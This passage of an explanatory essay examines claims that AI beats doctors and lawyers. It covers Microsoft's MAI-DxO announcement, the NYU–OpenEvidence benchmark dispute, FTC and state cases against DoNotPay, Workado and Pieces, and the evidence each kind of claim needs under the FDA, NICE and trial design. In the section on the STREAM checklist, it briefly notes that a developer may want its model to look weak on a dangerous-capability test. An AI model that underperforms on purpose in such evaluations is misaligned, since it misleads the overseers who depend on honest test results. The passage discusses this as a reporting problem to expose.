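| Fox Business's headline, 2026 | "outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses" |

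Microsoft published the main caveats, but only near the end of the announcement, after the title, the ratio and several paragraphs of results. King and Nori wrote there that the doctors had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, that the system still needed testing on everyday illnesses, and that it was not approved for clinical use.

Other statements in the announcement went beyond what the test showed. King and Nori wrote that AI's reasoning could in many respects "exceed those of any individual physician", although they had tested no specialists. They also wrote that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than doctors. This is true of its cheaper setting, but the setting that scored 85.5% was not cheaper than doctors. The opening paragraph gives the higher accuracy and the lower cost in consecutive sentences, so a reader would naturally assume that the same setting achieved both.

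The ratio also depends on the doctors' own accuracy. No system can be four times as accurate as doctors who are right more than 25% of the time. In 2026, Microsoft let doctors use reference works and they scored 36.1%, so even a perfect system would have been only 2.8 times as accurate.

Mikhail (2025), in Fortune's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, reported the doctors' working conditions and the choice of difficult cases only near the end. The article also mistakenly described the system as trained on the US medical licensing exam, which Microsoft had mentioned only as an older and weaker kind of test. Several headlines in 2026 were more precise. Fox Business named generalists, and ICT&health specified a "simulated" diagnosis. These headlines described a study that found a smaller lead but had stronger evidence for it.

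### General models against clinical tools

Companies also compare AI systems with each other. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are programs that answer doctors' questions using medical literature. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, researchers at NYU Langone Health compared these two tools with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

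The first version of the paper used only two public benchmarks. One was HealthBench, which OpenAI created, and an OpenAI model graded the answers, including those of another OpenAI model. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer criticised this circularity, the "marketing-adjacent claims" and the risk that the models had seen the questions in training. The researchers removed company figures on how many doctors used the tools. They also replaced the single grader with three models from different companies.

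More importantly, the researchers added 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU's internal version of GPT during their work. These questions had never been public. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, Google's free AI search summaries 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. The physicians found no significant difference in harmful content or invented facts, but 100 questions are too few to reveal rare errors.

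Reviewers also objected to drawing conclusions about whole categories of AI from two clinical tools and three general models. The researchers dropped their grouped statistics, but the final title still compares the two categories. Press coverage went further. Dennstädt's piece in *Medicine* ran under a headline about "specialized small language models", although the NYU group had written that it did not know how the clinical tools were built.

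OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It objected to the public benchmarks and accused the NYU group of an undisclosed conflict of interest because NYU had asked for access to OpenEvidence to build a competing product. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the senior researcher, Eric Oermann, as standing by the study and its disclosures. The objection to the benchmarks is sound, and the reviewers had already raised it, but it does not apply to the 100 private questions. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had also advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam a year earlier, and asks whether the company would have called the exam unrepresentative if its tool had done badly.

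A second study then reached the opposite result. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared. In the study that followed, physicians compared answers to more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence's own users and rated its answers above those of three general models. The company supplied the questions, helped to collect the data and paid the physicians. The questions were also much longer than those in the NYU study. Each kind of system did better on questions from its own users, so neither result shows which is better for doctors' questions in general.

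A third test, NOHARM, measured how often AI tools gave dangerous advice. Four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and general models did so in 8.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools did not differ significantly from each other, but Doximity, which makes one of them, still claimed that its tool had outranked OpenEvidence.

OpenEvidence chose a different number from the same project, taken from a part in which physicians could use any tool they liked. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that "Physicians Choose OpenEvidence Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined" because they had used it for 22.3% of their responses and all other external chatbots for 19.8%. Physicians used neither for at least 57.9% of responses. The headline also omits the word "external", and the trial had only 101 physicians, divided among three groups. Even a large lead would have shown only which tool physicians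 preferred. In the same press release, OpenEvidence advised readers to take NOHARM's safety results "with a grain of salt".

### How substantiation works

Substantiation is the evidence that an advertiser must hold before making a claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement under a general ban on deceptive business practices. The requirement applies to claims about AI in the same way as to claims about other products.

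The FTC first considers what an advertisement states or implies to a reasonable member of its audience. An advertiser is responsible for reasonable misreadings, even unintended ones. A patient might take "four times as accurate as doctors" to cover ordinary illnesses and the patient's own doctor, while a physician reading the same words in a medical journal might not. Vague praise such as "world-class care" needs no proof because nobody can test it. A caveat counts only if people are likely to notice and understand it, so a sentence near the end of a page may not correct a misleading headline.

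The evidence required depends on what the claim means. An advertiser who writes "studies prove" must have studies that prove the claim. For other claims, the FTC considers the kind of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing it, and what experts in the field would want to see. For health claims, it generally expects randomised trials.

Finally, the advertiser must have had the evidence when it made the claim. An advertiser who guesses correctly has still broken the rule, although the FTC may then see little reason to bring a case. This matters for AI because a company challenged over a claim can truthfully reply that its newest model would pass a test nobody ran on the advertised model.

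### The "robot lawyer" and other cases

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Customers could use it to draft contracts and court complaints or to challenge parking tickets. Its website carried a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared its abilities with those of human lawyers. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) notes that the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosts for young people.

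A reasonable customer would understand "robot lawyer" to mean that the service could do these tasks about as well as a lawyer. To support that claim, DoNotPay could have given the same tasks to its software and to several lawyers, then asked other lawyers to judge the results without knowing who wrote them. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed at a human lawyer's level and had hired no lawyers to check its quality. It therefore had no substantiation for the claim, even if its documents were good.

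DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order of January 2025 made it pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has tested the claim and has sufficient evidence for it. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman that month, wrote that if software could give accurate legal advice, protecting lawyers' monopoly would probably not serve the public.

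Workado advertised that its detector could tell AI writing from human writing with 98% accuracy, but that figure came from the wrong kind of text. The FTC put the true figure at 53%, which the law firm Benesch compares to a coin flip. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, Workado said it had trained the detector on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material, but had tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. Even an accurate figure for student essays would have misled a customer who wanted to check a website. Workado paid no penalty, but it had to drop unsupported accuracy claims, notify customers, and report to the FTC every year for four years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025).

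States also have consumer protection laws. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would require about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. It would also require a definition of "severe", since a company can lower the rate by counting fewer errors as severe. Texas concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain to customers how it defined and calculated such figures.

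### The FTC since the change of policy

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant. It acted under a White House plan for the agency to review past orders and drop those that "unduly burden AI innovation". Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) calls it uncommon for the FTC to set aside an order without a request from the company.

In the Rytr case, the FTC had objected that customers could use the program to write fake reviews, not that its advertising was inaccurate. The new commissioners decided that possible misuse did not make a product illegal. The FTC promised in its announcement to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". Holland & Knight (2026) calls this a "dual approach", in which the FTC brings fewer cases about what AI can do but continues to pursue false claims about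 its abilities.

The cases of 2026 fit that description. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over a falsely advertised AI marketing service called "Active Listening". It also settled with Air AI, which had promised small businesses growth and earnings. The judgment was for $18 million, but the operators will pay $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount, according to CFO Dive. Neither case required the FTC to decide whether an AI system outperformed a professional. The rule that DoNotPay allegedly broke still stands, but a developer whose product works now has less reason to fear a federal case over a weak comparison with professionals.

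In a policy proposed in July 2026, the FTC warned that, under the same law, companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. This would extend the idea of deception from a company's claims about its product to the product's output.

### Europe and Britain

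British rules come closest to the American ones. The advertising industry's code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, and medical claims may need evidence from human trials. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine anyone. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, a government body, has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

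The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices lets courts and authorities demand proof of a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the company cannot supply it. No single EU rule requires the company to hold that evidence in advance, but in practice a careful company would collect it first in either system. A separate directive requires comparative advertising to compare relevant and verifiable features objectively. It covers comparisons that identify a competitor, so it clearly applies to a company that names a rival's program, but perhaps not to one that claims to beat "doctors". The EU also bans misleading claims about the performance of software that counts as a medical device.

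### Claims that advertising law does not cover

Most American hospitals are non-profits, over which the FTC has little authority. State officials would therefore have to police many of the websites that Jin and colleagues examined, even though the FTC would expect a company to prove the same kind of claim.

Research papers are also largely exempt. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a US appeals court ruled that a company could not sue a competitor for false advertising over a scientific article's conclusions on a disputed question. The judges thought scientists should settle such disputes by publishing replies. The court also protected a company that accurately repeated the article's conclusions in its marketing. A seller can therefore advertise the conclusions of a weak study without being liable, at least to competitors, if it reports them accurately.

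Newspapers are responsible for their own headlines, and press freedom protects most honest mistakes. Microsoft's announcement falls somewhere between news and advertising. It promoted the company but described MAI-DxO as a research demonstration that nobody could buy, so it is unclear whether it could have deceived any consumer into a purchase.

Securities law covers statements to investors, and a false statement can violate it if it would have mattered to someone buying shares. Fraud cases usually also require proof that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, while the FTC does not have to prove intent. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

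The law on informed consent covers a surgeon's advice to a patient, including the urologist's claim that robotic prostate surgery was "best and safest." It generally requires doctors to explain the important risks and alternatives. A patient can usually win damages under that law only after an injury, and only by showing that a proper explanation would have led to a different choice.

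## What evidence each kind of claim should need

Under American advertising law, experts in each field largely decide how much evidence is enough. Medical researchers have written several standards for studies of AI since 2020. Most are reporting standards, which list what researchers must disclose. Few specify what kind of study a claim needs, or what result would support it.

A badly designed study can follow a reporting standard perfectly. Suppose researchers test an AI program against two trainee radiologists who get ten seconds per scan, and they disclose these conditions. Readers can then see that the comparison is unfair, but the researchers can still announce that AI beats radiologists without violating the standard.

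### Standards for reporting a study

Studies of diagnostic accuracy compare a test's answers with the best available evidence of who has the disease. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) supplements an older 30-item checklist with 18 new or modified items. Under the guideline, researchers should explain how they handled their data, how they tested the program and whether it might be biased against some groups.

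Older papers often left such things unclear. Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, pointed out that even the word "validation" had several meanings. Programmers often use it to mean tuning a program during development, while doctors tend to mean a final test on new patients. A program "validated on 10,000 scans" may therefore never have been tested on a scan that its developers had not already used to improve it.

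DECIDE-AI applies to the first small studies in which professionals use a system on real patients. According to the review *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it concentrates on whether the system is useful and safe, how people work with it, and how to prepare for a larger trial. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers have to describe current practice, who is meant to use the system, and at what point in a patient's care.

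CONSORT-AI covers reports of finished trials, and a companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial plans. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a report under CONSORT-AI should explain how people and the AI interacted, what skills the users needed and what went wrong when the system made errors.

Developers of general AI models publish many of their test results in model reports, outside medical journals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for these reports. It was written for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of it suits any comparison with people. Under the checklist, the developer reports the exact version tested, the number of questions, the number of test runs and the uncertainty in the score. If the developer compares the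 model with people, it explains who they were, how it recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. It also states what result would have disproved its conclusion, and whether it recorded that condition before the test.

A developer running a weapons test may want its model to look weak, while one claiming superiority wants it to look strong. The same disclosures help expose both distortions. Some details are too dangerous to publish, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. Developers who keep test questions secret to prevent leaks could do the same. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves.

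### Standards for what a study must show

In 2009, an international group published a framework in *The Lancet* for the order of evidence in surgery. It is called IDEAL, after its five stages. IDEAL does not cover AI, so the last column below is only a rough translation.

| Stage | In surgery | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A surgeon tries a new operation on one or a few patients | Professionals try the system on a few real cases and make every decision themselves |
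| Development | A few surgeons refine the operation and report every case | Developers correct faults and record each version |
| Exploration | More surgeons take it up, measure their learning and agree on how to test it | More hospitals use it and measure how staff learn to work with it |
| Assessment | Researchers compare it with existing surgery, usually in a randomised trial | Researchers compare it with existing care in the same way |
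| Long-term study | Registries look for rare and late harm | Hospitals link every use to what later happened to the patient |

The da Vinci robot reached the American market nine years before IDEAL appeared, and was in wide use long before large trials assessed it.

In 2024, researchers in Utrecht published guidance in *npj Digital Medicine* on claims that AI outperforms doctors. VPH Institute's *The trouble with “AI beats doctors” stories* summarises the advice to authors, editors and reviewers: a claim should be specific, put in context and grounded in data, and the paper should openly describe the conditions of the study. "AI beats dermatologists" is not specific, because it names neither the task nor the dermatologists. An earlier review in the *British Medical Journal* showed the need for such guidance. The typical study of AI and medical images compared the program with only four clinicians,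 and some studies included non-experts.

The Utrecht guidance would improve many headlines, but it doesn't specify how many doctors or patients are enough. More recently, Nichol and colleagues asked a panel of experts how to run ethical trials of AI that works without a clinician checking each result, and the panel produced nine recommendations. Sullivan (2026) supports them in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* but raises a similar objection, that terms such as "bias assessment" leave the key decisions to the researchers. A trial plan should instead set thresholds in advance and state what will happen if the system misses them.

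Suppose a program screens for eye damage from diabetes. The plan might state that if the program's detection rate is at least 5 percentage points lower in one ethnic group than in patients overall, clinics will stop using it for that group. Without such a rule, researchers who find a gap of 7 points can call it acceptable, especially if the rest of the results are good.

Sullivan also wants trials to compare whole paths through care, from screening to treatment. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 have eye damage. An existing clinic screens 500 people, finds 50 cases and gets 80% of those to a specialist, so 40 people receive treatment. An AI program in local pharmacies screens 800 and finds 80 cases, but only 45% reach a specialist, so 36 receive treatment. The program is just as accurate and screens far more people, yet fewer patients get treated. A doctor examining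 the eye might also notice a problem the program wasn't designed to find, such as a swollen optic nerve.

Sullivan acknowledges that the panel was small, entirely American and focused on this one disease. But setting thresholds in advance is good practice in any field, because it stops people from adjusting the standard to suit the result.

### What the FDA requires

A company that sells diagnostic AI in the United States usually needs FDA authorisation through one of three routes. The 510(k) route requires the device to be equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. None of these routes requires a company to prove that its software outperforms professionals, so authorisation supports that claim only if the company also submitted a suitable comparison.

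Software updates posed a problem for this system because a significant change could require a new application. The FDA now lets companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan consists of the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

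For example, a company that makes a mammography program might plan to retrain it for a new scanner. The company could promise to test each new version on 5,000 stored scans and to release a version only if it misses no more cancers than the old one. This is close to what Sullivan wants, because the company commits to the test before it knows the result. But such a plan protects the program's existing performance, so the original evidence would have to include a comparison with radiologists.

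Generative AI, which writes free text, is harder to test than a program that only marks a scan. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. Its stated aims include risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes to classify devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It also suggests stricter controls for programs that patients use themselves, since patients are less likely to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

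The paper's most unusual idea is to assess AI somewhat the way doctors are assessed. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Companies might also have to monitor the general model their product is built on, which another company may own and update.

None of this is in force. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and consists largely of 26 questions. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived, with conflicting advice. The requirements may soon change, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include AI and surgical robots.

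### NICE and the surgical robots

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to use. In April 2025 it allowed hospitals to use 11 robotic systems for soft tissue and orthopaedic surgery while researchers spend three years gathering more evidence. NICE's *Robot-assisted surgery for soft tissue procedures* (2025) covers five of them, including the da Vinci.

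The companies must confirm that they have agreements to produce the evidence, and they must report to NICE every year. If they don't, NICE can withdraw its permission. At the end of the three years, they must submit their results, and NICE will decide whether the NHS should use the robots routinely. NICE advised hospitals to consider this when they negotiate the length of their contracts.

The evidence was limited at the start. NICE's reviewers prioritised 20 comparative studies, of which 13 concerned the da Vinci X and Xi and only one was a randomised trial in Britain. They concluded that robotic surgery was "generally comparable" with other minimally invasive surgery. It probably cost more over one year, but could become good value if each patient gained at least the equivalent of 36.5 more days in full health. There was little or no evidence on long-term survival or quality of life.

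Experts told NICE that learning curves were the main obstacle to interpreting the studies, most of which did not clearly report the surgeons' experience. NICE therefore wants future studies to adjust their results for surgeons' experience and to state which robot was used. It also mentions REINFORCE, a randomised trial of how NHS hospitals introduce robots.

This is a sensible compromise for a technology that many hospitals already own, because patients can benefit now and companies have a reason to produce evidence. But the maker of one of the five robots, the Senhance, had not sent NICE a submission, and the robot's approved uses were not fully public. NICE also left prostate surgery out of the decision because robots were already "established practice" there. Permission for the other operations may be just as hard to withdraw once hospitals have trained surgeons and signed contracts.

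### Minimum evidence for five claims

The two tables below turn this guidance into a minimum for each of five claims. An asterisk marks a requirement inferred from the evidence on surgical robots and AI. The others come from the standards and recommendations described here, including the argument for randomised trials in Thirunavukarasu (2023), *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?*

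| Claim | Comparator | Outcome | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores higher on this test | A described group of people, tested under stated conditions | Score, with its uncertainty | Both sides answer the same new questions* |
| More accurate than these professionals in practice | The people who do the work now, with their usual resources* | Correct answers on real cases, checked against what later happened* | Both sides assess consecutive cases without seeing each other's answers* |
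| Improves outcomes when professionals use it | The same service without the AI | Health, or another result that people care about | Randomised trial |
| Can safely work alone | The existing path through care | Serious harm, missed follow-up and handling of failures | Test without acting on the answers, then supervised use, then a trial or staged rollout* |
| More reliable than professionals | Professionals handling a similar mix of cases* | Serious failures, by severity and by group of patients* | Large trial, or complete records from many places* |

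| Claim | Size | Independence | After a version change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores higher on this test | About 1,100 questions to show a lead of 80% to 75%* | An outside body checks anything the developer keeps secret | Name the new version and repeat the test* |
| More accurate than these professionals in practice | At least 25 professionals, and about 300 cases to show a lead of 80% to 70%* | Outside researchers choose the cases and judge the answers* | Repeat on stored cases, then check a sample of new ones* |
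| Improves outcomes when professionals use it | About 200 patients per group for common errors, tens of thousands for deaths* | People who don't know the groups judge the outcomes* | Follow a plan, written beforehand, for which changes need new evidence |
| Can safely work alone | 30,000 cases without a serious failure to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000* | Outside reviewers confirm that the system met its thresholds | Restore supervision until the new version meets the same thresholds* |
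| More reliable than professionals | About 47,000 cases per group to show that a failure rate fell from 0.10% to 0.05%* | Outsiders can check the records of both use and failures* | Start counting again, or give old data a weight chosen in advance* |

None of these standards sets a sample size, so the sizes here are inferred. They come from the formulas for a trial with an 80% chance of success and for a run without failures, and they assume independent cases. Having the AI and the professionals answer the same questions usually reduces the number of cases needed.

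The minimum of 25 professionals comes from a separate calculation. Suppose doctors' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of *k* randomly chosen doctors then has a margin of error of:

**1.96 × 10 ÷ √k**

The margin of error is about 14 points with two doctors, 10 with four, and 4 with 25. Adding more cases does not reduce it. A study with four clinicians, the typical number in the *British Medical Journal* review, therefore provides little evidence about clinicians in general.

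Proving one of the five claims does not necessarily prove any of the others. Software can improve outcomes without being more accurate than professionals, for example by saving them time for difficult patients. A system can be safe enough to work alone without outperforming usual care, provided it is not worse by more than a suitable margin. Good results with a professional present do not show how the system would perform alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people assisted by the same AI, though it adds that these tasks cover only part of medical practice.

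### One headline at five levels

In the summer of 2026 the magazine Reason ran an article by Elizabeth Nolan Brown headlined "AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests". It described Brodeur and colleagues' study of OpenAI's o1, including a test on written case studies in which the model listed the right diagnosis 78% of the time and doctors about 30%. The table shows a possible headline for each claim. Only the first describes a result from the study, and the others are invented to show what evidence their wording would need.

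| Claim | Headline |
|---|---|
| Scores higher on this test | OpenAI's o1 gets 78% of written case studies right, doctors about 30% |
| More accurate than these professionals in practice | At eight hospitals, AI diagnoses emergency patients more accurately than the doctors on duty |
| Improves outcomes when professionals use it | Fewer emergency patients die when doctors consult AI, trial finds |
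| Can safely work alone | AI sends low-risk patients home as safely as doctors do, trial of 60,000 finds |
| More reliable than professionals | AI misses fewer heart attacks than emergency doctors across 40 hospitals |

Reason's headline was fairly careful because it mentioned tests. But the article then suggested that AI could assist doctors and "perhaps even produce better patient outcomes". Better outcomes are the third claim, and the study had not measured them.

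The experiment on 76 emergency patients came closest to the second claim because it used real records. At the first stage, o1 scored about 12 percentage points higher than the better of the two doctors. If we treat the model's cases and that doctor's as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in the doctor's favour to 27 in the model's. Comparing their answers case by case might narrow the interval, but the analysis would still cover only two doctors.

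A headline can include such limits and still attract readers. When two AI systems did well in *Nature* studies in June 2026, The Next Web titled its article *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* and included in the same headline that "none of the patients were real".

### Trials first or faster adoption

Thirunavukarasu, then a doctor at Oxford, wrote that "no benchmark can replace RCTs" (randomised controlled trials). He argued that only a well-designed trial in ordinary practice could justify using language models to give clinical advice. Even an accurate chatbot might harm patients by making it harder to reach a person, or might change how doctors make decisions. Nobody can predict all such effects. ICT&health's *Medical AI races ahead of safety, experts warn* (2026) reports a similar warning from researchers at Flinders University in Australia that good results in controlled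 studies do not guarantee safe use in hospitals.

On the other side, Brown argues that AI systems could already help in many kinds of care "if we let them", and criticises state laws that restrict AI therapy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, but also hospitals and employers that pay for health care.

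RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves. The models would then be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

Thirunavukarasu's requirement is right for a claim about patients' health, but it is too strict as a condition for any use at all, because a doctor can safely use a program whose answers are quick and easy to check. Some of the objections to demanding trials should change how researchers run them, even if they do not remove the need for trials.

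### Models change before trials finish

By the time a five-year trial ends, the software it tested will usually no longer be sold. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that both systems studied, Google's AMIE and the German system MIRA, ran on models that were already outdated when the results appeared.

This is a good reason to avoid a separate trial for every version. One alternative is a platform trial, which runs continuously under one set of rules. New options can join while old ones leave, and they share a comparison group. If each group needs 200 patients, testing three AI versions in separate trials would require 1,200 patients, while a platform trial would require 800. Platform trials can also be quick. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and had shown by June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced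 deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

A platform trial has to compare each version's patients with control patients treated during the same months, because care and patients change over time. If a missed cancer takes two years to appear, the trial also needs two years of follow-up for each version.

Researchers can also test an AI service that changes over time instead of a single version. They would randomly assign which hospitals use the AI, and the developer could update it during the trial under a plan fixed at the start. The result would then apply to the software together with its rules for updates. Good results from several earlier versions could mask harm from the final one, so researchers should also report the results for each period.

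Between trials, developers can retest new versions on stored cases, but a test becomes less trustworthy each time they reuse it. Suppose a developer tries 20 new versions, none better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks better is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). An outside body should therefore hold the test cases, replace them regularly and publish the number of attempts.

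### Delay costs lives

If an AI system saves lives, every month of waiting costs some. But if it does harm, early adoption costs lives instead, and people may take years to notice. Let *p* be the probability that the system is beneficial, *B* the number of lives that adopting it now would save during the wait for a trial, and *H* the number it would cost before anyone noticed the harm. Adopting it now saves lives on average if:

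**p > H ÷ (B + H)**

Suppose a trial takes a year, and the system either prevents or causes 100 deaths a year. If nobody would notice the harm for ten years, *H* is 1,000, and immediate adoption makes sense only if we are at least 91% sure that the system helps. If good monitoring would reveal the harm within a year, *H* is 100 and the threshold falls to 50%. If monitoring revealed it in three months, the threshold would be 20%.

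People who want faster adoption therefore have a strong reason to support better monitoring. But the calculation assumes that monitoring works. Voluntary reports miss many injuries, and some harms take years to appear.

A staged rollout can shorten the wait. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the new system, in random order. With 20 hospitals, five might start every three months, so all would have it within a year. Researchers compare the hospitals that have started with those still waiting. REINFORCE uses this design for surgical robots in the NHS. The design is harder to analyse than an ordinary trial because most of the patients in the AI group come later, so researchers have to separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed during the year, such as a bad flu season.

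### Professionals never passed such tests

Doctors were allowed to practise without a trial that randomly assigned patients to trained doctors or to no doctor, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's proposal draws on how physicians are evaluated, through exams, supervision and public reporting.

Professionals make mistakes, so an AI system should not have to be perfect, and researchers should measure both by the same standard. A trial does this, and often gives a hospital its first reliable figure for its own doctors' error rate.

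But passing an exam is better evidence of competence in a person than in an AI. A medical student who passes can usually also recognise that a patient is in pain or that a scan is upside down, so the exam doesn't have to cover everything. A model can pass the same exam and fail at something no doctor would. The text-only model, for example, outscored radiologists without seeing the X-rays. Doctors also spend years under supervision before they work alone. If AI is to qualify like a doctor, it should have an equivalent period of supervised practice, which the FDA's proposed clinical confirmation step could provide.

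The burden of proof also depends on the claim. A company that says its software outperforms a hospital's doctors needs evidence comparing the two. The hospital doesn't need such evidence to call its doctors qualified, because that claim makes no comparison.

### Randomising once AI looks better

Doctors generally consider a trial ethical only when experts are unsure which option is better, a condition called equipoise. If an AI system correctly diagnoses twice as many cases as doctors do, it may seem wrong to randomly assign half the patients to go without it.

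High test scores leave much uncertainty about whether patients will do better. Many surgeons thought minimally invasive surgery was better for cervical cancer until the LACC trial found it was worse. A trial of an AI system also takes nothing away from patients in the comparison group, who get the care they would have had without it.

If the AI is better, fewer patients miss out on better care when researchers assign more of them to it, as the German LAP-01 trial did with the prostate robot. An independent committee can stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. When a hospital can afford the system for only some wards, a random draw is also a fair way to choose them.

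The objection becomes correct once good trials have shown that a kind of AI saves lives. Researchers should not then withhold it from patients to test a small update. They can compare the new version with the old one instead, so that every patient gets AI.

### Large effects without a trial

No randomised trial is needed to show that parachutes save lives, because the effect is huge and immediate, and people know what happens without a parachute. An AI system with a similar effect would not need a trial either.

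The formula for hidden confounding, used earlier for bile duct injuries, shows roughly how large an effect must be before hidden confounding is unlikely to explain it. If patients do 1.2 times as well with AI, a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were about 1.7 times as common in one group and raised the risk 1.7-fold, and differences of that size are ordinary. To explain a tenfold improvement, both numbers would have to be about 19.5, which is very unlikely in a careful study.

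Waymo's record is an example of a large effect outside medicine. Human drivers would have had about 5.6 times as many injury crashes over the same distance. To explain that gap, a hidden driving condition would have to be about 10.7 times as common for human drivers and also make an injury crash about 10.7 times as likely, so the claim of fewer injuries on city streets does not need a randomised trial. The same data cannot show smaller differences reliably, such as whether a new version of the software is 10% safer than the last.

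Microsoft's diagnostic system also scored much higher than generalists on a test, but its effect on patients' health could be small enough that only a randomised trial would detect it.
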